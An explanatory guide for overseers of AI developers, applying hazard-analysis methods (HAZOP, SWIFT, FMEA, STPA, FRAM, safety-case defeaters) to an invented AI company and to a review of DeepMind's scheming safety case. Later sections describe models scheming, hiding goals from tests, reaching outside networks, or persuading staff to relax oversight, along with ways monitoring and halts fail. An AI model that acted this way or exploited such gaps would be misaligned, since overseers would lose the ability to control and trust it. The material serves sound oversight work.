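The consequence is a hazard from the overseer's first list, and the team has now found one way it could happen. If the cyber team replies that 20 attempts at every task would take months, it could repeat a few of the most important tasks and tell the committee which ones it did not repeat.

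### SWIFT and FMEA

HAZOP is slow, and two related methods are often more practical. The first, the *structured what-if technique* (SWIFT), covers larger pieces of a system at a time. ASEMS's *SWIFT* describes a team of four to eight people who work through categories of question, such as human error, equipment faults and emergencies. In each category, they first call out as many what-if questions as they can, and a recorder writes them down. They then discuss each question's consequences, the existing safeguards and what to recommend.

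At the invented company, someone might ask "What if the evaluation lead falls ill in the second week?" or "What if both test teams need the same computers?" A HAZOP team working through one stage at a time could easily miss these problems because they don't belong to any one stage.

The leader also prepares a checklist, which the team uses at the end of each category to look for omissions. In one passage of ASEMS the leader sends the checklist to the whole team before the first session, but in another the leader keeps it from the experts. Keeping it from the experts is safer, because an incomplete list strongly influenced people in the fault-tree experiments.

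*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the ways each component or step can fail. The analyst assumes a failure and traces its effects, whereas a HAZOP team starts from a deviation and looks for both causes and effects. At the invented company, one entry might be "The block on network access stays off after a restart", with the effect that the assistant can reach outside computers.

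FMEA is popular in medicine. The 2025 review *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found it in 48 of 62 studies. Hospital teams typically map the process, list the possible failures at each step, and score each for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection. They multiply the scores to decide which failures to tackle, although this calculation has serious flaws.

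Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran SWIFT and a healthcare version of FMEA on the same process at a clinic service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Experienced leaders guided each workshop of five staff members, none of whom had used such methods before. Turner (2018), in *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, recorded the hours of an eight-day HAZOP study of an offshore oil project with 12 full-time attendees.

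| Method | Time in one real use | Information needed | Tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | About 58 hours for 24 parts of the oil project | A detailed, current description of every part | Departures from what a particular part should do, with their causes |
| SWIFT | 2 hours for the clinic process | Officially the same documents as HAZOP | Human errors, outside events and problems that cross several parts |
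| FMEA | 5½ hours for the clinic process, without lunch | A list of components or steps and how each can fail | Single failures and their effects |

These times are only a rough guide, because Potts and colleagues fixed the length of their workshops in advance and an oil project is much larger than a clinic's procedure. At Turner's average of 2 hours 25 minutes per part, the five test stages would take about 12 hours, or nearly 100 hours of staff time for eight people.

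An overseer with one free afternoon should use SWIFT on the whole release process. ASEMS advises considering HAZOP for any section where the controls are very complex or the consequences could include several deaths. A model that might help someone attack a hospital could cause several deaths, so the overseer should ask for a HAZOP of the stages that test for this, even if SWIFT found little. HAZOP is also easier to check afterwards. ASEMS notes that oversights in a what-if review are hard to spot because it has no formal structure to check against, whereas a full HAZOP record shows which guide words the team applied to which parts.

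FMEA suits a single critical safeguard, such as the block on network access or the switch for withdrawing the assistant. ASEMS's *FMEA/FMECA* recommends that the designer carry it out, so the overseer's role is to request and read the analysis.

Crawley describes a HAZOP team that did not notice that a drain valve's spring was too strong to let any oil out, because the symbol on the diagram did not show the type of valve. Crawley suggests FMEA for critical equipment of this kind. A team could miss a fault in a box marked "automated scorer" for the same reason.

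### How the methods go wrong in use

Crawley remembers leaders who recited pairs such as "no, flow" in a staccato voice, and teams that applied every guide word to every property even when the result was meaningless. He prefers leaders to ask concrete questions, such as what happens if a particular pump stops. Concrete questions are also better in AI reviews. A tired tester may have nothing to say about "less elicitation" but will probably answer "What did you drop when the new tool broke on Wednesday?"

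Leaders can save time by choosing the useful pairs beforehand. They are now expected to do this under the international standard for HAZOP, according to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), which adds that the team should be free to suggest more. A developer that chooses the pairs can leave out an awkward one, so the overseer should ask to see which pairs it omitted.

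Beginners often write down a cause instead of a deviation. Primatech gives the example of a mechanic replacing a one-way valve. Under the guide word REVERSE, the deviation is that the mechanic fits the valve backwards, but beginners write "improper maintenance". "Careless testing" would be a similar mistake in the release example. Anyone can check whether the team made one attempt or twenty, whereas judging whether testing was careless requires knowing what to look for.

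Long days make all this worse. Haugen and Rausand recommend sessions of no more than two hours, and the New South Wales Department of Planning recommends half a day at most. The team that Turner studied averaged more than seven hours a day, including short breaks. Crawley warns that a team can tire within five minutes, and that the leader should then stop, even halfway through a part. At the invented company, the team should be fresh when it reaches the last stage, the report to the committee.

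**Reviews can skip start-up and maintenance.** ICI designed HAZOP for large plants that run steadily, and Crawley thinks start-up and shutdown still need more attention. In the refinery example, the air got in after a shutdown. For an AI company, the equivalent of steady running is a planned two-week test of a finished model, and the equivalent of maintenance is a small change after release, such as a new filter or a little more training. The overseer can ask which tests the company repeats after such a change, and what happens when an urgent fix has to go out on a Sunday.

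Crawley also wants teams to identify a "safe holding position", a state in which a plant can wait after something goes wrong. The invented company might hold the assistant at a few hundred customers while it investigates a problem. This would help only if the product team could stop further sales and withdraw copies already in use.

**Single-failure thinking.** According to the New South Wales guidelines, FMEA is not effective at finding combinations of failures, and a HAZOP team can miss them too if it only looks at one part at a time. Suppose the cyber team runs out of time, skips three tasks and records this in its log, but the evaluation lead, who has only ten pages, leaves it out of the summary. The committee, which could have delayed the release, then unknowingly approves an assistant that nobody has fully tested. Primatech's remedy is to treat the whole process as one extra part. When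 examining that part, the overseer could ask which two mistakes would together let a dangerous model through.

An overseer who works through the guide words without an expert will finish with questions and no answers. ASEMS warns that SWIFT depends entirely on what the participants know. A board member may think to ask whether 20 attempts are enough, but only someone who has seen the results can say that the success rate was still rising at the twentieth. If the company will not send that person, the overseer should record the question as open and raise it as a challenge.

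Experts in the room can also cause trouble. Haugen and Rausand's list of pitfalls includes people who defend a design because it is theirs, and people who just say "No problem". When someone says this, the leader can ask which safeguard they are relying on and have the recorder write down the answer.

### Does a trained model have a design intent?

HAZOP depends on knowing what each part should do. An engineer chooses the temperature of a distillation column and so can say when it is too hot. Nobody chooses the job of each part of a trained model. The company selects the data and the goals of training, and training then sets billions of internal numbers. If nobody knows what a number is for, it makes no sense to ask what MORE or REVERSE would mean for it.

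The company can write down how it wants the model to behave, but that gives the team one enormous part with a vague intention, as if the refinery's engineers had written only "make kerosene safely". The objection seems to me correct about the inside of a model.

 It does not apply to testing and release, because people designed that process and can say what each stage is for.

IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) supports using HAZOP in this way. As Primatech explains, the standard counts a step in a sequence of operations as a part, and it lists testing the instructions for critical activities among the method's uses. One of its worked examples covers emergency planning. Crawley mentions a HAZOP of a written procedure that found the procedure itself to be dangerous. Doing this well takes some care. Primatech criticises another of the standard's examples, on a procedure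 for sounding train horns in a yard, for confusing guide words with deviations.

The team also has to state the right intention. If the company says the purpose of elicitation is to run its standard instructions, testers who run them have not deviated from that intention, even if a determined user could get far more out of the assistant. Primatech warns that teams miss scenarios when they pick properties from a checklist instead of working out the full intent. The overseer should therefore write each intention in terms of what the committee needs to know, and let the company object.

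A HAZOP team is also limited to what is in the description of the process. If the company's diagram leaves out the training team, nobody will apply a guide word to its work. The standard suggests a final "common sense check" with a checklist, and the overseer can use the table already made of who directs whom. Comparing it with the diagram takes a few minutes and would show that the training team is missing.

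Even a thorough HAZOP of the process does not test the assistant itself. The team can find that the testers gave it too few attempts, but someone must then run more to learn what it can do.

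## Third step: ask how each decision could be unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method behind the earlier table of who directs whom, starts from decisions, such as whether to stop the cyber team's tests halfway through. A HAZOP of the team's five stages would probably not raise the question of who can stop the tests, because stopping is not one of the stages and the team would never apply a guide word to it.

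The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example of an accident in which no part failed. An airliner landing in Moscow in 2012 touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without their signal, the thrust reversers, which use the engines to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment. Increasing power would have been the right decision if the reversers had deployed.

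### The four stages of STPA

The handbook divides the method into four stages:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the *control structure*, a model of who directs whom and what feedback they get.
3. Go through each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Each answer is an *unsafe control action*.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and why a sound decision might have no effect. Each explanation is a *loss scenario*.

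An overseer who has followed the first step already has a list of hazards and a simple control structure. For the later stages, it also matters that every controller has beliefs about the thing it controls, which engineers call its *process model*, and rules for deciding what to do, which they call its *control algorithm*. The release committee's beliefs come from a ten-page summary, and its rules might include a score above which it will not release the assistant. Leveson and Thomas also warn against assuming that orders will be obeyed. The control structure shows that the committee can order the product team to restrict the assistant, but the team may ignore the order.

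### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

In the third stage, the analyst checks each control action against four possibilities:

1. Nobody gives it, and a hazard follows.
2. Somebody gives it, and a hazard follows.
3. Somebody gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or continues too long.

The fourth category applies only to actions that last for some time, such as braking. Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the cases within each one. The second category alone covers every occasion on which a committee might wrongly approve a release.

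A written entry has five parts: who acts, which of the four ways applies, the control action, the circumstances that make it unsafe, and the hazard. The circumstances should be the actual state of affairs, such as "when the assistant can break into hospital networks". Beginners often describe a belief instead, as in "The committee approves release when it wrongly believes the assistant is harmless", or a result, as in "The committee approves release, causing a cyberattack". A belief belongs in the fourth stage as a possible cause.

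### Two decisions at the invented company

The release committee approves releases. The company's description did not mention anyone who could halt the tests, so suppose that the overseer asked, and the company replied that the evaluation lead can do it. Going through the four ways for each decision might produce these entries:

| Control action | Way | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
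| Approve release | Not given | The committee does not approve a repaired version while customers are using one with a known security fault | Not on the list |
| Approve release | Given | The committee approves release when the assistant can break into hospital networks and its safeguards would not prevent this | Safeguards are too weak for a dangerous capability |
| Approve release | Mistimed or out of order | The committee approves release before the biology team has reported | The committee believes the assistant is less capable than it is |
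| Approve release | Continued too long | The committee leaves its approval in force after the training team has changed the assistant | Customers use a version that nobody tested |
| Halt the tests | Not given | The lead does not halt the tests while the assistant can reach outside computers | The assistant can reach computers outside the test |
| Halt the tests | Given | The lead halts the tests for good when the cyber team has tried only the easy tasks | The committee believes the assistant is less capable than it is |
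| Halt the tests | Mistimed or out of order | The lead halts the tests nearly three days after the assistant gains access to outside computers | The assistant can reach computers outside the test |
| Halt the tests | Stopped too soon | The lead restarts the tests before anyone has closed the outside connection | The assistant can reach computers outside the test |

The first entry matches none of the hazards from the first step, which Leveson and Thomas treat as a sign that a hazard may be missing. The overseer should therefore add the hazard that customers keep using a version with a known fault. A board member who thinks of delay as the safe choice could easily overlook this hazard.

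The entry about an approval that continues too long depends on what the company means by approval. If the committee says yes once and never revisits the decision, the approval has no duration and the fourth way does not apply. But then nobody has to renew it after the assistant changes. The overseer can ask when the approval expires.

The company may object that some entries are impossible because it already has a safeguard, such as a block on network access. Leveson and Thomas would keep these entries, because an analyst using STPA assumes the worst case and the safeguard may not work. As with hazards, the overseer can restate each entry as a requirement, such as "the committee must not approve a release before both test teams have reported", and the company can cite its safeguard in reply.

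### Tracing a late halt to its cause

In the fourth stage, the analyst takes an unsafe control action, such as the halt that came nearly three days late, and works backwards to find possible causes. A person may make an unsafe decision because the rules for deciding are poor, because somebody else gave a bad instruction, or because of a false belief. The person may hold a false belief because the information was wrong, late or impossible to obtain, or because they misread or ignored it.

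Suppose the block on network access stays off after a restart at seven in the evening on the first Friday of testing. The computers keep a record of outside connections, which goes to the company's IT staff. They read it at nine on Monday morning and spend an hour finding out whom to tell. The evaluation lead takes half an hour to decide, and the cyber team takes ten minutes to shut everything down. The total delay is

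62 h + 1 h + 0.5 h + 0.2 h ≈ 64 h

The evaluation lead had the authority to halt the tests but received only scores and test logs, so she or he believed all weekend that the assistant was inside its closed environment. The IT staff had information showing otherwise but couldn't halt the tests. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing a control structure can expose this kind of mismatch between authority and information. An automatic message to the lead would be the more useful remedy, because it could save more than 60 hours, whereas a faster way of shutting down would save at most ten minutes.

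An explanation such as "the lead did not know" is incomplete, because the company cannot fix the problem without knowing why the lead did not know. Leveson and Thomas say it is also a mistake to simply list causes, such as "log read late" and "block off". Such a list hides how the causes combine and reduces the analysis to something like an FMEA. Here the late reading did harm only because the block was off and the log went to the wrong people.

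The analyst also has to consider how a sound decision could fail to take effect. The lead might order a halt on Friday evening when nobody on the cyber team is answering messages, or the test computers might finish every queued task before they stop.

The overseer could challenge the company to show that someone who can halt the tests will learn of an outside connection within 15 minutes, at any hour. A record of a rehearsal, with the times of the alarm and the shutdown, would show this. Whether 15 minutes is short enough is harder to judge, because it depends on how much the assistant can do in that time, and an overseer without model expertise will need help.

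### FRAM: can harm arise when every part works as intended?

Analysts use STPA to look for decisions that are unsafe in particular circumstances. They use the *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, to study ordinary work. As Carlucci and colleagues explain, the analyst assumes that the controls work as designed and asks whether normal variations could still combine to cause harm.

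The analyst first lists the activities in the system, which FRAM calls *functions*, and describes each one by up to six *aspects*. For the evaluation lead's function, "to summarise the results", these might be:

- **Input**, which starts the work: the scores and test logs.
- **Output**, the result: the ten-page summary.
- **Precondition**, which must hold first: both teams have finished.
- **Resource**, which the work uses up: the lead's time over the weekend.
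- **Control**, which regulates the work: the limit of ten pages.
- **Time**, which sets limits on when the work happens: the committee meets on Monday.

The output of one function is usually an aspect of another. For example, the cyber team's scores are an input to the summary, which is an input to the committee's decision. The analyst traces these connections and asks how each output normally varies in precision and timing. The main question is what happens if several functions vary at once, each within the range that people consider acceptable.

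Suppose the testers write down 80% of their doubts, the lead has room for 80% of those, and the committee notices 80% of what the lead includes. Few managers would complain about any one of these figures, but the committee has considered only about half of the doubts (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If a tight deadline lowers each figure to 70%, the share falls to about a third. FRAM's term for such a combination is *resonance*. Carlucci and colleagues describe their example without numbers, and the ones here are invented, but the calculation shows why an investigator might not find any one person who made the mistake.

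FRAM works best when the analyst can watch people at work, because written procedures may not match what they do. It also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. A model that deliberately worked against its overseers would violate this assumption, so FRAM may miss hazards that come from misalignment.

### STPA and FRAM at a generic AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues applied both methods to the composite company from their STECA study. The company's staff use an AI coding agent, and the STPA model had three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineers, and the agent. They give particular attention to one unsafe control action, in which the safety staff stop the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This might happen because the staff see the danger in time but have to follow a slow approval procedure, or because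 the warning sits in a queue before it reaches them.

Many of their other loss scenarios would be familiar to anyone who has worked in a large organisation:

- Someone knows that stopping the agent is the safe choice but would pay a personal price for doing it.
- Each team assumes that another team is watching.
- Staff see so many harmless warnings that they stop reacting to serious ones.
- After one unnecessary halt, colleagues are less willing to obey the next.

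An overseer could ask about all of these without knowing how the agent works. For example, they could ask what happened to the last person who halted something and turned out to be wrong.

In one of the four patterns that the FRAM analysis produced, policies gradually loosen. A manager grants an exception for an urgent project, and somebody deletes an alert that has never caught anything. Each change is reasonable, but the same policies govern the engineers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, so all of these become laxer together. A company that counts them as separate layers of protection would then overestimate its safety.

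Another pattern occurs suddenly, when the company replaces the model with a more capable one but leaves the safeguards tuned to the earlier model. The overseer can ask when the company last adjusted each safeguard and compare that date with the date the current model arrived.

In the other two patterns, checks on the agent lose their independence. As the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, its past work becomes the standard for judging its new work. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation alongside its code and tend to confirm the explanation instead of forming their own view.

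Carlucci and colleagues also report two patterns that they discarded. They dropped one, in which information leaks out as a side effect of the agent's work, because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. They dropped the other, in which the control systems themselves gradually decay, because it was a matter of ordinary software quality. Analysts seldom publish the ideas they reject, and doing so here makes the remaining four patterns more credible because it shows that the researchers were willing to drop a pattern when they found a good reason to.

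The four patterns are hypotheses, because Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm that any of them occurs in a real company. They recommend that developers report figures over time, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. An overseer with that access could see the policies loosening without understanding the model. For example, the company should explain a rise from 12 exceptions in January to 90 in June.

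### Prompts for finding causes of loss of control

A person tracing an unsafe decision at an AI company may struggle to think of causes beyond "nobody told the lead". In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list prompts for this stage. They went through each part of a simple control loop, in which people control a system containing an AI, and asked how the AI might cause that part to fail. They compare the results to guide words. The table paraphrases some of their prompts and adds a question an overseer might ask the invented company.

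| Part of the loop | Prompt | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding | People relax a precaution because no accident has happened yet | Which precautions have you dropped since the last release, and on what evidence? |
| Rules for deciding | People depend on the system too much to switch it off | What would a week without the assistant cost you, and who would object? |
| Rules for deciding | The AI acts faster than people can respond | How much can the assistant do before you could reach a decision? |
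| Beliefs | People underestimate what the AI can do | Which test result would have changed your mind about its abilities? |
| Beliefs | Training has produced a goal that the tests cannot tell apart from the intended one | In which test would an assistant with a different goal have behaved differently? |
| Beliefs | Conditions change after release and nobody notices the effect on the AI | How do customers' tasks differ from the ones you tested? |
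| The AI system | The AI ranks its goals in a different order from its designers | What does the assistant do when finishing a task conflicts with following a rule? |
| Feedback | Information about the AI is late, partial or wrong | What do you know about its behaviour that does not come from the assistant itself? |

Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Human controllers check samples of the chats and adjust the agent. In one scenario, the controllers miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples and make the wrong adjustment. In another, training has taught the agent to value privacy so highly that it does not flag chats when doing so would identify the people in them. Barrett and colleagues found the prompts straightforward to use and many of them relevant, but they wrote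 the prompts and invented the agency themselves, so this is weak evidence that the prompts would help anyone else.

They also state that their framework does not attempt to address alignment. Several of the prompts do involve an AI with the wrong goals, but they cover only what would follow if the AI had such goals and its controllers did not know. An overseer can use them to find out whether the company would notice and what it would do next, but not whether the assistant actually has the wrong goals.

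The framework covers a system in operation, but not its design or training. It also leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves. Barrett and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

### Variation between analysts and the effort required

STPA involves many judgements, and people do not make them consistently. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) tested whether analysts who repeated an STPA would get the same results, and how well those results matched a benchmark. Agreement was weak to moderate in both tests, and much the same for two related methods. STPA identified the most risks of the three. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared four methods, and STPA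 performed best overall. However, a different analyst used each method, so the result may be due to the analyst rather than to STPA.

Combining several people's analyses may help. Dallat, Salmon and Goode found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that a related method was highly valid when they pooled their participants' analyses. This is only indirect evidence for STPA, but it fits the earlier advice to have reviewers write their lists alone and then merge them. Two reviewers could each spend less than an hour working through the four ways that "approve release" could be unsafe.

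A full STPA takes far longer. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a large public hospital that had recently installed two radiotherapy machines. The machines adjust the beam during treatment as the patient's tumour moves. An outside team of four medical physicists led the analysis, working mainly with two physicists and two radiation therapists from the hospital. They started with online meetings, settled the first control structure in person several months later, and held more rounds of meetings for the later stages.

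| Stage of the hospital's analysis | Number |
|---|---|
| Control actions | 21 |
| Unsafe control actions | 108 |
| Loss scenarios | 595 |
| Loss scenarios chosen for further work | 61 |

The outside team did not need to know how the manufacturer's software worked. Hindmarsh and colleagues treated it as a black box and studied the decisions and information around it. An overseer can do the same with a model, but will miss faults inside it. The outsiders at the hospital were also radiotherapy specialists, so their success does not show that someone new to the field could have led the work.

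The hospital analysis produced about 28 scenarios for each control action. At that rate, the five control actions in the invented company's table, plus the halt, would produce about 170, so somebody has to choose which to pursue. The hospital staff rated a scenario as interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to the machine's tracking system, or if it was hard to fix. That is sensible for people improving their own work, but an overseer should not let a developer choose this way, because the developer could rate an awkward scenario as uninteresting. Every STPA entry can be traced to a hazard and then to a loss, so the overseer can start with the scenarios that could kill people.

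Carlucci and colleagues saved time by having a language model draft about 250 loss scenarios and another instance group them into about 30 types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. As with the developer's list, reviewers should write down their own scenarios before reading the model's.

The months of meetings at the hospital suggest that overseers should not count on a quick result from STPA, although Leveson, who developed the method, claims in the handbook that it takes much less time than traditional methods. An overseer with only one day could take the two or three decisions with the worst possible consequences, check each for the four ways it could be unsafe, and trace only the entries that could lead to deaths. The record should list the other decisions as unexamined, so that nobody later mistakes a short analysis for a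 complete one.

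## Fourth step: search the safety argument for reasons it could fail

Once the overseer has an independent list of hazards, they can read the developer's safety case and look for reasons its argument could fail.

An overseer can check the safety argument one claim at a time, much as a HAZOP team works through a plant part by part. Some claims take knowledge of AI models to judge, but others fail because nobody defined a word or looked for a counter-example.

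### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety engineers write their safety cases in a notation called *claims-arguments-evidence* (CAE). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as a statement about the world, evidence as data that supports a claim, and an argument as the inference that connects them. An argument can also connect several small claims to a larger one. In a diagram, the case looks like a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

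The invented company might argue as follows for its coding assistant:

- **Main claim:** no customer can use the assistant to break into a hospital's network.
- **Claim 1:** the assistant cannot break into the cyber team's practice network. The evidence is the logs of its attempts, all of which failed.
- **Claim 2:** a real hospital's network is at least as hard to break into as the practice network. The evidence is a letter from a hospital's head of security.
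- **Claim 3:** customers receive the version that the cyber team tested. The evidence is the release record.

All three smaller claims could be true and the main claim still false, because a customer might give the assistant a hacking tool it did not have in the tests. To close this gap, the company has to add a *side-claim*, such as "customers cannot give the assistant any useful tool that it lacked in the tests". Once the company writes this down, an overseer can see that the side-claim is probably false.

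In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International make such side-claims central to a stricter way of writing and reviewing safety cases. They ask for steps that are *deductive* wherever possible, meaning that the smaller claims and the side-claim together guarantee the larger one. If a step goes through a list of hazards, the developer therefore needs evidence that the list is complete.

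This helps an overseer who made an independent list in the first step. The developer has to claim explicitly that it has listed all the hazards, and the overseer can disprove that claim with a single real hazard that appears only on the overseer's list.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a reason to concentrate on this part of a case. It states that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check the system against its safety requirements. It traces the accidents to requirements that missed some hazards, and cites the 737 MAX and its single sensor as a typical example.

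### Listing defeaters branch by branch

A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim, or the step that supports it, may fail. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe three types:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, a customer has already used the assistant to break into a clinic.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the logs leave out every attempt that crashed.
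- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why accurate evidence does not support the claim. For example, the logs are complete, but the assistant had only one attempt at each task.

A reviewer starts at the main claim and works down one branch at a time. For each claim, they ask what would make it false and whether that has ever happened. For each piece of evidence, they ask who produced it and what it leaves out. Where a claim rests on evidence or other claims, they ask whether it could still be false even if everything supporting it were true. They number each doubt to match the claim it concerns, so the developer can reply to it directly.

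Starting near the top of the argument makes sense, because a change to the main claim may make doubts lower down irrelevant. Reviewers should also watch for words whose meaning changes from one level to another. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give the example of "uplift", the extra help an attacker gets from AI, which might have a stricter meaning at the top of a case than at the bottom.

Under Assurance 2.0, the developer can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. If some doubt remains, the developer can accept it openly as a *residual doubt*, after assessing the risk. The case is incomplete until the developer has dealt with every defeater in one of these ways. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each defeater and its likely effect on the argument, especially when someone dismisses the defeater.

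Some engineers score a case by the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found, such as 12 out of 20. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this method and notes that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A developer could also raise the score by listing trivial doubts and answering them, so an overseer should read the eight unresolved defeaters instead of relying on the score.

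A *counter-case* combines several doubts into one argument. Bloomfield and Rushby define it as a case for the opposite of the main claim, which in this example is that a customer can use the assistant to break into a hospital. Reviewers often reach only the weaker conclusion that the developer has not justified its claim, which is usually enough for an overseer because the developer is the one asking for approval.

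Trying to prove the developer wrong also changes what people notice. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

### How much a test result is worth

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Evidence that is about equally likely in both cases is worth little. One measure they discuss is

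(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. It is close to 0 for weak evidence and close to 1 for strong evidence.

Take the claim that the assistant cannot break into the practice network, and suppose that every attempt fails. If the claim is true, failure is certain. If it is false and the assistant succeeds on 5% of attempts, as in the earlier example, a single attempt still fails 95% of the time. The value of one failed attempt is therefore

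(1 − 0.95) / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.03

By the same formula, 20 failures in a row score 0.47 and 100 score 0.99. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting numbers on evidence like this. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are enough. An overseer can just ask the cyber team, "If the assistant could do this, how often would your test have missed it?"

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

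In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument was roughly this:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic *situational awareness*, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
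2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing the model to an employee. The argument was that oversight at companies has stopped all but the most skilled employees from committing sabotage, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model did poorly on most.

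This is a good argument. Its conclusion follows if its premises are true, and DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of two abilities, which is much easier than proving that its aims are good. DeepMind also made its tests public and listed objections to its own reasoning.

### The April 2026 review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, so the whole review took about four months of one person's work. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the team otherwise had little contact with the company. The evaluation organisation METR has also published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

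The reviewers worked in this order:

1. They studied safety cases, CAE and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. They examined its scope, its purpose and the decision it was meant to support, and checked the logic of every step.
4. They drew a model of the system, with the people and software around Gemini.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the model could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
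6. They weighed the test results and looked for counter-examples to the premises.
7. They brainstormed counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

For the logic check, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The published list has 20 defeaters, and the reviewers mark 10 of them as already noted by DeepMind. An overseer could have found those 10 by reading DeepMind's paper carefully. But the reviewers point out that DeepMind neither estimated the risks from these defeaters nor explained why those risks were acceptable.

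The other ten are more interesting here because they show what outsiders added. For example, the reviewers argue that a model could cause severe harm with only one of the two abilities. A model with little awareness of its situation might find the facts it needs in its instructions, and a model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities.

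### Findings that needed no model expertise

The last column of this table is a judgement about what each finding required, not something the reviewers recorded.

| Finding | How someone could reach it | Model expertise |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind does not define "severe harm" | Read the main claim | None |
| "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Read the main claim | None |
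| The main claim covers every severe harm from a misaligned model, but the text discusses only scheming | Compare the diagram with the text | None |
| People under ordinary oversight have caused enormous losses | Look up past accidents | None |
| An employee could give the model dangerous access by mistake | Ask how staff use it | Little |
| Nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same ability | Read the test descriptions | Some |
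| Software around the model could supply part of the missing stealth or awareness | Model the whole system | Considerable |
| A model that fails these tests might still have the ability in real use | Weigh the test results | Considerable |

Questions about scope are the easiest to ask, and their answers affect the rest of the review. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to adopt their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They write that if they had been in close contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. An overseer with legal powers can do both in the first week.

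Customers have a similar problem. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues started from DeepMind's case and imagined a robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for its robots. They concluded that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which frontier developers do not currently provide to customers.

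The accidents in the table are relevant to DeepMind's comparison with employees. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper, with no worked examples, so they looked for cases that contradicted the claim.

Faulty software can cause large losses without any stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

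The examples weaken DeepMind's claim but do not disprove it. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both it and the CrowdStrike failure were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about sabotage. DeepMind could reply that a mistake like CrowdStrike's gets through once in a very large number of updates, while a saboteur has to get one through on purpose. But a saboteur can disguise a harmful change as an honest mistake, and a model that writes thousands of changes has that many chances to get a harmful one through. The bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention in passing, is a closer match than either example, because a trader there deliberately hid his positions from his managers.

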